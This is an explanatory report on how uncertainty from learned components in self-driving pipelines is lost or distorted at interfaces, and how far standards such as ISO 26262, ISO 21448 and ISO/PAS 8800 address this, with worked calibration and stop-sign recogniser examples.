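# Uncertainty passed between learned components in autonomous systems: what dependability frameworks cover and what they leave out

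## Dependability and the uncertainty of learned components

An autonomous car, drone or aircraft turns sensor data into movement through a series of software components. Many of these are now learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from programmer-written rules. A learned component makes mistakes, but it can often estimate how wrong each output may be. Uncertainty propagation is the effect of uncertainty in one component's output on the outputs and uncertainty of the components after it.

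A detector might give a figure at the roadside a 60% probability of being a pedestrian, 30% of being a cyclist and 10% of being something else. If the planner, which chooses the car's path, receives only the label "pedestrian", it cannot allow for the 40% chance that the label is wrong. Suppose the figure is a cyclist moving at 5 metres per second, but the software assumes a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. Its forecast of the figure's position two seconds ahead will be off by 7 metres.

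Interfaces like this are common. According to *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021), perception systems typically pass only each object's most likely class and estimated state to forecasting, although detectors often compute probabilities for every class. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that most forecasting methods still do not account for upstream uncertainty.

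### Dependability, and how failures spread

The standard vocabulary for trust in computing systems comes from a 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. A second definition supplies a test: a system is dependable if it avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability takes in several attributes:

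- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo modification and repair

Safety and availability can conflict. A car that stopped whenever its detector's output was uncertain might be safe but would often be unavailable. From here on, "dependability framework" means a standard, method or architecture for achieving, showing or maintaining dependability.

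The taxonomy also distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, internal and external, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the bad state or never uses it. When an error does reach the interface of component A, A fails, and Avižienis and colleagues treat that failure as an external fault for component B, which receives A's service. That fault can then cause an error in B, which may lead B to fail as well.

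A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates the chain. A test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. The fault was in the design, which "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (NTSB, quoted in Streetsblog, 2019). The wrong class was the error, and it became an external fault for path prediction once perception passed it on. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, while the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software assumed that she was travelling in the same direction as the car, in the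 next lane. Other faults had to coincide for the car to hit her. By the time the software registered an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the design relied on the human operator to take over, and the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

The taxonomy fits less well where nobody can specify correct service. For example, it is unclear whether a detector that gives a real pedestrian a 60% score is delivering correct service or failing. Two Bosch engineers, Gansch and Adee, argued in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020) that the fault-error-failure model becomes ambiguous in such cases and does not adequately address the effect of uncertainty on dependability. The taxonomy's closest equivalent to a confidence score is its distinction between signalled failures, which come with a warning, and unsignalled ones, but this distinction is binary and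 cannot express degrees of confidence.

### The pipeline, its operating conditions and its safety case

A pipeline is a set of components connected in sequence, and a self-driving car's pipeline typically has four. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions, prediction forecasts where they will go, planning chooses the vehicle's path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Some developers instead train the whole sequence as one network. This removes the interfaces, but Ivanovic and colleagues point out that it also makes the effect of perceptual uncertainty hard to inspect, because no explicit class probabilities pass between stages for an engineer to examine or alter.

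Every such system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its designers mean it to operate. The Uber software, for example, was meant to drive the car only on designated routes that the company had already mapped. A system can leave its ODD without anyone noticing. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example of a stop-sign recogniser whose domain is "public streets in Germany". The car leaves this domain by crossing into France, but it may also leave it while still in Germany if the authorities change the design of the sign.

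A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is a type of assurance case, which *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) breaks down into top-level claims, a supporting argument, and the evidence for that argument. The same paper proposes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds on its suppliers' cases and checks that what one component guarantees matches what the next requires. Suppose a planner brakes early whenever the pedestrian probability passes 20%. The planner then requires a trustworthy probability, and a supplier's guarantee about how often the top label is right does not meet that requirement.

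### Kinds of uncertainty and how networks estimate them

Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge in the model. The detector's 60% could reflect either. If the figure is distant and half hidden behind a van, the image itself is ambiguous and more training would not help. If the figure is plainly visible but the training set held few people pushing bicycles, more examples probably would. The distinction depends on the model as much as on the world. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, classes the variability of weather and traffic as aleatoric, but treats uncertainty about their effects as epistemic where engineers have modelled or tested those effects poorly.

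Gansch and Adee add ontological uncertainty, meaning complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system or its surroundings. They give the example of an astronomer whose model contains two planets when a third exists. Better measurements of the two will not correct the model. The distinction matters for the Tempe crash, where, according to IEEE Spectrum, the software could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. Passing on a full set of class probabilities would therefore have helped little by itself, because the system could not assign the correct class at that location.

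Three techniques for estimating uncertainty recur in research on pipelines. The drone-navigation system in *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) uses all three.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Dropout sampling continues this during operation and runs the same input through the network many times (32 times per image in the drone system). Each pass uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

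An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. The drone's controller has an ensemble of five. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to diverge where the data are sparse, so their disagreement also indicates epistemic uncertainty. The drawback is having to train and run several networks.

The network can output a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single velocity. Training then minimises a loss of the form (y − μ)²/2σ² + ½ log σ², where y is the true value. A large σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the logarithmic term, so the network learns to predict high variance where the data are noisy. This variance is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

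If three ensemble members predict 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second, each with a variance of 0.01, the average predicted variance is 0.01 and the variance of the three means is about 0.027. Adding the two gives a total variance of about 0.037, most of which comes from disagreement between the models. All of these techniques are approximations, and none guarantees that the resulting number matches the real chance or size of a mistake.

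### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. When a calibrated detector assigns 60% confidence to a set of objects, about 60% of them are what it reported. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it for a classifier, a tester groups outputs by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size.

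Suppose a detector makes 1,000 classifications. It reports 90% confidence for 600 of them and gets 480 right, which is 80%. It reports 60% for the other 400 and gets 220 right, which is 55%. The detector is overconfident by 0.10 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Position forecasts need a different measure because there is no single right label to count. One can check, for instance, whether the true position falls inside the forecast's 90% region nine times out of ten. Shah and colleagues compare predicted with observed frequencies across the range of probabilities and report the average distance from perfect agreement.

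Detectors are often poorly calibrated, so a reported confidence of 60% may not mean that the detector is right 60% of the time. Ivanovic and colleagues examined a large driving dataset released by Lyft, the only public one they found with class probabilities. The probabilities were nearly always close to certainty, even for objects whose label changed during observation. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) cites 2024 work by Cao and others showing that the uncertainty estimates of forecasting networks can also be poorly calibrated.

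A low ECE does not show that a detector's confidence scores are informative, or that they are reliable throughout the ODD. A detector that assigns 70% confidence to every object and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. Averaging can also hide poor calibration in part of the ODD. If a detector assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 objects and correctly identifies 840 of 900 by day but only 60 of 100 at night, its overall accuracy is 90% and its ECE is again zero. At night, however, it is wrong four times as often as its scores imply.

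### Doubt about one output and doubt about a failure rate

Per-input uncertainty is a component's run-time estimate of how wrong a particular output may be, such as the 60% for the figure at the roadside. It varies between objects and over time for the same object, and a planner can respond to it by slowing the vehicle.

Failure-rate uncertainty is the assessor's doubt about how often a component fails, given limited test data. In the stop-sign recogniser example of Kläs and colleagues, the safety target is a probability below 0.002 of missing a stop sign without a warning, and the assessor wants 99.99% confidence that the component meets it. The test set holds 100,000 images of stop signs. A rate of 0.002 would mean 200 misses, but a component with a true rate slightly above the target might miss fewer than 200 by luck. The assessor therefore accepts the component, before any allowance for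 warnings, only if it misses fewer than 149. The difference of about 50 misses is the margin for finite data. This margin is fixed before the car leaves the factory and does not change when a particular sign is dirty or half covered by a branch.

A component can have good evidence about its failure rate and none about the uncertainty estimates it produces at run time. Two recognisers could each miss 140 signs in the test, one giving low confidence on nearly all of its misses and the other reporting 99% confidence that there is no sign. Both would pass with the same failure-rate evidence, but only the first gives the planner anything to act on when a miss occurs. A full safety argument does combine the two quantities, and Kläs and colleagues count a miss as a safety violation only if the component fails to flag it. They also observe that existing arguments about quantitative targets rest mainly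 on statistical testing and treat run-time estimates qualitatively, if at all. A framework can therefore easily seem to cover more than it does. For example, a requirement to bound a detector's failure rate with a stated statistical confidence concerns uncertainty, but a manufacturer could satisfy it with a detector that passes on only the label "pedestrian".

### What Arnez and colleagues claimed in 2022

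The drone paper by Arnez and colleagues, presented at the European Dependable Computing Conference in 2022, combines a simulated flight experiment with a proposed architecture for managing risk at run time. In the introduction, they write that earlier frameworks that use uncertainty estimates for "dynamic dependability management" (management during operation) "focus only on DNN-based perception tasks", where DNN stands for deep neural network. They add that these frameworks ignore the propagation of uncertainty through the pipeline, the interactions between components that estimate it, and the possible effect on performance and safety.

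Arnez and colleagues cite two works for this. Henne and others (2019) address the management of uncertainty in perception for autonomous systems, and Asaadi and others (2020) use a perception component's uncertainty to quantify assurance in an autonomous aviation system. Later, Arnez and colleagues write more broadly that existing dependability frameworks "do not consider the impact of uncertainty propagation" in systems whose components estimate their own uncertainty. This most naturally refers only to the frameworks that use perception uncertainty, because it directly follows a reference to them, though taken alone it would cover every dependability framework. The paper mentions two automotive safety standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, only as sources of the advice to use monitoring functions. It does not examine what either standard requires for uncertainty at the interface between two components.

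Later papers make similar complaints about other targets. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes uncertainty estimates as mostly a diagnostic that developers seldom build into planning or control. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) criticizes perception research for treating uncertainty as a property of the detector's output without asking whether resolving it would change the plan. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, write that "existing frameworks" lack a principled way to carry uncertainty from perception to planning while guaranteeing safety in real time, but the frameworks they review are motion planners. These remarks suggest that engineering researchers still tend to drop uncertainty. They are not evidence about standards, because a standard can require work that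 researchers rarely do or omit work that some of them do well.

Extending the 2022 claim to standards therefore requires checking the standards themselves. To refute the extended claim, a passage would have to address what happens to a per-input uncertainty estimate after it leaves the component that produced it. Mentioning uncertainty or requiring a bounded failure rate would not be enough.

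## What the established frameworks ask of a learned component

Developers of a self-driving car usually work to three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers functions that prove inadequate even though nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI inside the vehicle. Frameworks from outside ISO include UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products; AMLAS and SACE, two assurance methods from the University of York; and VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance on machine learning, and two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are jointly developing a process standard under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324.

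The table shows whether each framework addresses what happens to a per-input uncertainty estimate after it leaves the component.

- "Required" means that a manufacturer could not comply without dealing with this.
- "Permitted" means that general duties leave room for the work, but a manufacturer could comply without doing it.
- "Absent" means that the question lies outside what the framework analyses.
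- "Open" means that the framework's subject alone does not settle the answer.

| Framework | What it analyses | What a learned component needs | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Hazards from malfunctions | Development rigour that matches its integrity level | Absent |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards from insufficient specification or performance | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Permitted |
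| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Errors of AI elements that affect vehicle safety | Evidence from tests alone, after integration and in the vehicle | Permitted |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | Justified claims, including claims about neural networks | Permitted |
| AMLAS | The development of one learned component | A safety argument from requirements to deployment | Permitted |
| SACE | An autonomous system in its environment | A place in the system's safety case | Open |
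| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Trustworthiness of autonomous and cognitive systems | Evidence over the system's life cycle | Open |
| EASA guidance, ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation products | Assurance of data, training and the trained model | Open |

No framework in the table receives the verdict "required". Only the scope statements, contents lists and introductions of ISO standards are free. The verdicts on ISO documents are based on these free sections and on published accounts, so a clause in the paid text could change a verdict. The verdict on UL 4600 is based on a secondary account.

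### ISO 26262: malfunctions

Work under ISO 26262 starts with hazards of the whole vehicle. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity of harm (S0 to S3), exposure to the situation where it could happen (E1 to E4) and how well the driver could control it (C0 to C3). Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D. Low-risk combinations receive no ASIL and are rated QM, for ordinary quality management. For example, an event might cause life-threatening injury that the victim would probably survive (S2), in a situation that a driver can normally control (C2). This event rates QM at E1 and E2, ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. The components involved inherit the level, which sets how rigorously their developers must design, review and test them.

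ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including those at interfaces, such as a memory fault that changes a pedestrian score from 0.60 to 0.06 on its way to the planner. If the detector instead computes 0.60 as trained and the software passes on only the label "pedestrian", as specified, the planner loses the same information, but the standard does not cover the loss because nothing has malfunctioned. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) likewise state that ISO 26262 targets systematic and random failures and does not address the performance limits of AI-based components.

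The 2018 edition is still current. ISO lists a draft replacement for Part 6, on software, which its members are now reviewing. The draft exempts systems already under development before its publication date, so engineers will keep applying the 2018 text to current projects for some time.

### ISO 21448: functions that fall short

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. As ISO describes them, these hazards come from insufficient specification of the vehicle's function or its electronic elements, or from insufficient performance of those elements. Both problems can occur at an interface between learned components. The specification is insufficient if it calls for a message with only the top label when the planner needs the probabilities. Performance is insufficient if the detector reports a probability of 0.95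 for objects that it gets right 80% of the time.

Under this standard, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such insufficiencies, estimate the risk that remains and compare it with an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues list the principles behind these criteria, including positive risk balance, which means that the function's safety benefits should outweigh the new risks it introduces. Engineers then break the criterion down into validation targets for classes of scenario, with a stated statistical confidence. These targets concern failure-rate uncertainty, so a team can meet them without checking any individual confidence score.

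Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a driver-assistance feature that relies on a confidence score passed between components. The feature lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception component checks lane markings and road geometry, and the feature becomes available only when confidence in these conditions is high. If perception wrongly judges that the car is inside its ODD, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs steering. Under ISO 26262, they rate unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rate the same event S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, so they must assess the residual risk. They assume that this risk is too high and add a requirement for diverse sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD.

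The case shows that a component can fall outside ISO 26262's special requirements and still cause a hazard that analysis under ISO 21448 identifies. It also shows that such an analysis can leave out the uncertainty itself. The event is classed as a false positive, because perception reported a suitable road and the road was unsuitable. The analysis does not cover whether the confidence score was as reliable as the designers assumed when they set the activation threshold. If perception reports 95% confidence on a set of roads and is right about 80% of them, the feature wrongly becomes available on one in five of them, where the designers expected one in twenty. An engineer applying ISO 21448 could find this cause and write a requirement to address it, but could apparently also comply by using diverse sensing alone, provided that the residual risk was low enough.

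ISO 21448 has an annex section on machine learning, which Simkin's slide presentation *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) lists as Annex D.2, "Implications for Machine Learning". *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. Both can be true, because an annex can discuss machine learning without naming deep neural networks. The published edition of ISO 21448 is still *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). A second edition is at an early stage, and ISO (2026) opened a study of its working draft on 3 July 2026.

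### ISO/PAS 8800: AI inside the vehicle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. It adapts the two older standards to AI elements, tailoring ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extending ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level engineering and starts from the safety requirements allocated to the AI system there. The *AI system* here is the learned component together with supporting functions such as image pre-processing, and the *encompassing system* is the rest of the vehicle's driving software.

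Under this division of labour, information has to pass in both directions. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned estimator of a battery's state of charge, observes that an AI system may turn out to be unable to meet its requirements. The developers then have to revise the requirements or the safety concept of the encompassing system and repeat the process. The specification also assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into targets for the component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) disputes this assumption for cars that drive themselves with a human on standby.

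Two headings directly concern uncertainty. Clause 9, on deriving safety requirements, has a three-page section titled "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty". The title could refer to the detector's doubt about one object, the assessor's doubt about the detector, or the general difficulty of specifying a task as open as recognising pedestrians. The other heading, "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models", is in an annex to ISO's draft of August 2024. The annex is informative, which in ISO's vocabulary means that its guidance is not binding. It lists the topic under training measures, next to the tuning of training settings. This placement suggests that the draft treats calibration as a property of one model, without particular regard for the component that will receive the score.

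The published contents list also includes a cause-and-effect chain for AI errors, the integration and verification of the AI system, and measures during operation. Any of these sections could cover propagation, but none of the headings mentions it or the interface between one learned component and the next. This is only weak evidence that there is no such requirement, but the contents list gives no grounds for claiming that there is one.

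ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026 and abandoned two proposals for a revised PAS, the second on 16 March, according to the entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026). On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards instead. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology and leave methods such as machine learning to later parts. Neither scope statement mentions uncertainty. A rule about a detector's confidence scores would fit better in a later part on machine learning than in Part 2. Until the new series appears, ISO/PAS 8800:2024 remains the text to use.

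Other projects come closer to the subject. DIN, the German standards institute, lists two ISO technical reports, both begun on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) could cover calibration, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) could include an example of its use. Technical reports do not impose requirements. A separate proposal published by BSI, the British Standards Institution, would go further, with a clause of guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems. Its outline covers terms, applications and methods for producing an uncertainty estimate, but does not show whether the requirements would extend to the component that receives the estimate.

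### Frameworks outside ISO

Under UL 4600, an assessor checks the manufacturer's safety case against the topics in the standard. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, UL 4600 identifies weaknesses of neural networks, including non-determinism and vulnerability to adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause mistakes), and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. The planner that brakes early at a 20% pedestrian probability relies on an unstated claim that the figure is trustworthy. An assessor can require justification for that claim once the manufacturer writes it down, but the safety case may look complete without it.

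AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) guides a developer through the safety argument for one learned component. It starts from the safety requirements that the wider system places on the component and continues through data, training and verification to deployment. A developer could include a requirement for calibrated scores at the start and carry it through every later stage. AMLAS does not supply that requirement, because what the component must achieve depends on the analysis of the wider system. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes AMLAS as focused mainly on assurance during development, which leaves the use of uncertainty during operation largely to other methods.

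SACE, the companion to AMLAS, covers the whole autonomous system in a complex environment, including the interfaces that AMLAS addresses from only one side. VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is similarly broad and applies across industries. EASA's guidance and ARP6983/ED-324 deal with evidence about data, training and the trained model in aviation products. A framework with a broad scope can cover the propagation of uncertainty between components, but its scope doesn't establish that any clause requires this. An assessor applying one of these frameworks should check whether the interface definition of a learned component must state what a confidence value means and under which conditions it holds, and whether the receiving component's developers must show that they use the value accordingly.

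### A stop-sign recogniser under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates compliance by applying the specification to a traffic-sign recogniser. Hawkins works on safety cases at the University of York, and BSI published the guide. It restates many, but not all, of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 and shows how each one it restates leads to evidence.

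The recogniser receives frames from a video camera. A pre-processing step corrects the light level, removes noise and may reject an image that is too dark or noisy. The learned component then draws and labels a box around each sign. The boxes and labels go to an object database, which combines them with data from other sources, tracks objects over time and estimates where they are. A decision component reads the database and chooses what the car does.

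Hawkins derives the requirements from the vehicle downwards. An analysis under ISO 26262 fixes how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs that the car expects to meet gives an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. Each sign appears in many frames, so the system architect works out how many frames must contain a detection, and how far from the sign the car must first detect it to stop without harsh braking. Three safety requirements follow:

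- The component must detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where no stop sign exists, the component must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- Detected signs must lie within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The first requirement is measured over frames, but the hazard concerns signs. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds and would record about 115 frames at 20 frames a second. A component could reach 95% by missing about six scattered frames of every sign. If the tester averages over all signs, the component could also reach 95% by detecting nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. The database can make up for scattered misses, but not for the twentieth sign, because it receives no detections of it. The 95% figure is therefore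 safe only under an assumption about how misses cluster, which belongs to the interface between the component and the database.

Hawkins next translates the three requirements into terms a machine-learning team can test. The component must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, a score that combines how many signs it finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. It must maintain that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The developers must justify the threshold by showing that meeting it ensures all three safety requirements are met. Their justification must cover how overlap between boxes in an image converts to metres on the road.

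The evidence is thorough by the usual standards of component testing. The team starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes, and removes signs that do not occur in the UK. Synthetic images fill gaps in the coverage of bad weather. People who took no part in development assemble the verification set and add combinations known to be hard, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The selected model keeps its mean average precision at 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The team also looks beyond the component's own output when choosing between candidate models, by weighing how a missed sign and a false sign would affect the vehicle.

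It also signals uncertainty at run time, but only when pre-processing rejects an image. The encompassing system can then move to a safe state. Avižienis and colleagues would call the rejection a signalled failure. For every image that passes the filter, the database receives a box and a label, with no indication of how uncertain either is.

ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins restates it, requires developers to tell the encompassing system's team about known insufficiencies and any part of the input space where the component does not meet its requirements. Because this information is shared during development, it might lead the database's designers to trust all signs less in fog, but it gives the running database no indication that a particular sign in a particular frame is probably an advertising board.

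### Why average precision does not fix the confidence

A required average precision of 0.90 constrains only the order of a component's confidence scores, even though the component must produce those scores for average precision to be computed.

To compute average precision for stop signs, a tester collects all detections from the test images and marks each one as correct or false, depending on how well its box overlaps a real sign. The tester sorts the detections by score, highest first, and works down the list. At each correct detection the tester notes the precision so far, meaning the share of detections up to that point that are correct. In its simplest form, average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of real signs. Mean average precision then averages over classes or over several overlap thresholds. Suppose the test images contain five real signs and the detector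 produces six detections:

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 0.81 |
| 0.85 | yes | 3/3 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | no | | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | yes | 4/5 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | yes | 5/6 | 0.36 |

The average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.80 + 0.83) / 5, or about 0.93, which meets the requirement. Squaring every score changes all of them except those that are exactly 0 or 1, but it keeps the detections in the same order because the scores lie between 0 and 1. Each precision in the third column therefore stays the same, and so does the average. Any other transformation that preserves the order also leaves the average precision unchanged, even if it pushes all scores towards certainty.

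If the original scores were calibrated, squaring them makes them miscalibrated. Detections that were right 60% of the time now have a score of 0.36. Measuring the expected calibration error would reveal this change, but measuring only average precision would not.

The requirements on detection rate and position do not rule out squaring the scores either. The software counts a sign as detected when its score is above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 before squaring and 0.25 afterwards, the same boxes count as detections in the same places, so the component still meets the 95% and 1.2-metre requirements.

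The requirement on false detections mentions a probability above 99%, but it limits the component's confidence scores under only one of three readings, and then only at the very top. Taken literally, as a limit on how often false detections may happen, it would allow them in up to 99% of the frames without a sign, which Hawkins cannot have intended. If it means that at least 99% of such frames should be free of false detections, it limits a failure rate and not the scores. If it means that the component must never report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, it does limit the scores, but a component could still comply while reporting every advertising board as a stop sign with 98% confidence. Squaring the scores would even make compliance easier, because a false detection at 0.992 would drop to 0.984 although the detector had become no better at recognising signs.

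As specified, the component sends only boxes and labels, so the database's designers must decide how far to trust each detection. A developer may well want to add the score to the message. The requirements don't forbid this, but they don't define what the score would have to mean. Suppose the database starts from even odds that a sign is present and treats each frame as independent evidence. Three frames with a score of 0.60 give odds of 1.5³, about 3.4 to 1, or a 77% belief that the sign is present. If the component sent the squares of those scores, 0.36, the same three frames would give odds of about 0.18 to 1, or 15%. A car that stops when the belief passes 50% would stop only in the first case.

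The opposite distortion produces false stops. If an advertising board scores 0.40 in each of three frames, the database gives it a 23% probability of being a stop sign. Taking the square root of every score raises 0.40 to 0.63, so the probability after three frames becomes 84% and the car brakes for the board. The square root also preserves the order of the scores, so all three versions of the detector have the same mean average precision.

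### What integration and validation can catch

The frameworks require more than component tests. As Hawkins restates it, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to integrate AI components step by step, verify the result against the safety requirements, and then confirm that those requirements hold when the AI system runs inside the encompassing system. ISO 21448's validation targets also apply to whole scenarios. In such tests, a car whose recogniser passed on squared scores would drive past some stop signs. The team would record too many misses per 1,000 miles and have to find the cause, even though no clause had mentioned propagation. This is a strength, because a vehicle-level test covers every way one component's output can cause errors in the next, including ways nobody thought to specify.

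The tests are more likely to expose the problem if they contain many doubtful objects. In good light a sign may score 0.98, which squaring lowers to 0.96. After three frames the database's belief in the sign is above 99.9% with either set of scores, and the car behaves identically. Its behaviour differs for the half-hidden sign in fog. Hawkins puts such images in the component's verification set, but the measure there is average precision, which squaring the scores does not change. The change could affect a result only if the integrated tests, which run the database and the decision component, also included such cases.

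Retraining can also undo earlier tuning. Engineers may tune the database until the car passes its vehicle-level tests with a particular detector and its overconfident scores. If the team later retrains the detector on more data, the new version may reach the same mean average precision but produce scores on a different scale, which the database is not tuned for. Checking the new detector against the component's requirements would not reveal the mismatch. ISO/PAS 8800 has a heading for retraining, revalidation and renewed approval. A team that repeated the full vehicle validation for each new version would have a good chance of noticing the problem, but a team would miss it if it repeated only the component tests because the interface and requirements had not changed.

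## How uncertainty is lost or distorted between components

A change in a stop-sign recogniser's confidence scores can alter when a car brakes, even if the recogniser still meets all its component requirements. To find such problems before vehicle-level tests, an engineer can record, for each interface in the pipeline, what the sender can compute about its own uncertainty, what the message carries, what the receiver's designers took the message to mean, and how the receiver's output depends on the message. Any mismatch between these entries points to a possible fault.

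An engineer can test for the last entry by keeping the best estimate fixed, changing only the uncertainty, and checking whether the receiver's output changes. If the planner chooses the same path for a pedestrian scored 0.60 as for one scored 0.99, the uncertainty has no effect beyond the planner. Choosing the same path may be correct if the pedestrian is behind a crash barrier, so the test needs cases where the uncertainty should affect the path.

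The table lists five interface faults and a sign of each.

| Fault | What happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded alternatives | A label, threshold or average replaces the full estimate | The message stays the same when only the uncertainty changes, or flips while the score barely moves |
| Score read as a probability | The receiver calculates with a number that does not have the assumed meaning | Detections scored 0.8 are not correct about 80% of the time |
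| Unfamiliar spread | The receiver's training data held only certain or nearly certain inputs | The receiver does well on human-labelled inputs and much worse on real upstream outputs |
| Shared cause | A calculation treats errors as independent when one condition produces several | After one miss, another miss is far more common than the average rate |
| Feedback | The system's action changes what it observes next | Replayed recordings and live operation give different results |

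### Faults in what the message carries and how the receiver uses it

A detector with a cut-off of 0.5 sends the planner the same message for scores of 0.51 and 0.99, and sends nothing for an object scored 0.49. Suppose ten figures stand beside a road at night, each with a calibrated 30% probability of being a pedestrian. On average three of them are pedestrians, but the detector reports none. A cut-off can also exaggerate small changes in score, so that 0.52, 0.48 and 0.51 in successive frames reach the planner as present, absent and present.

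Averaging also discards alternatives. If a cyclist approaching a traffic island is equally likely to pass on the left or the right, the average path runs through the island. Adding a variance widens the predicted region but leaves it centred on the island, where the cyclist will not go.

Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, suggests that a system could reject a prediction, or delay its decision, until confidence is high enough. Rejection preserves the uncertainty only if the receiving component can distinguish a rejected detection from an empty road.

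A calibrated score can still be misread if the component that receives it takes it as the probability of a different event. Some detectors produce one score for whether an object is present and another for its class, given that it is present. If the score is 0.9 for presence and 0.8 for the pedestrian class, the probability that a pedestrian is there is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so a planner that uses 0.8 overestimates it.

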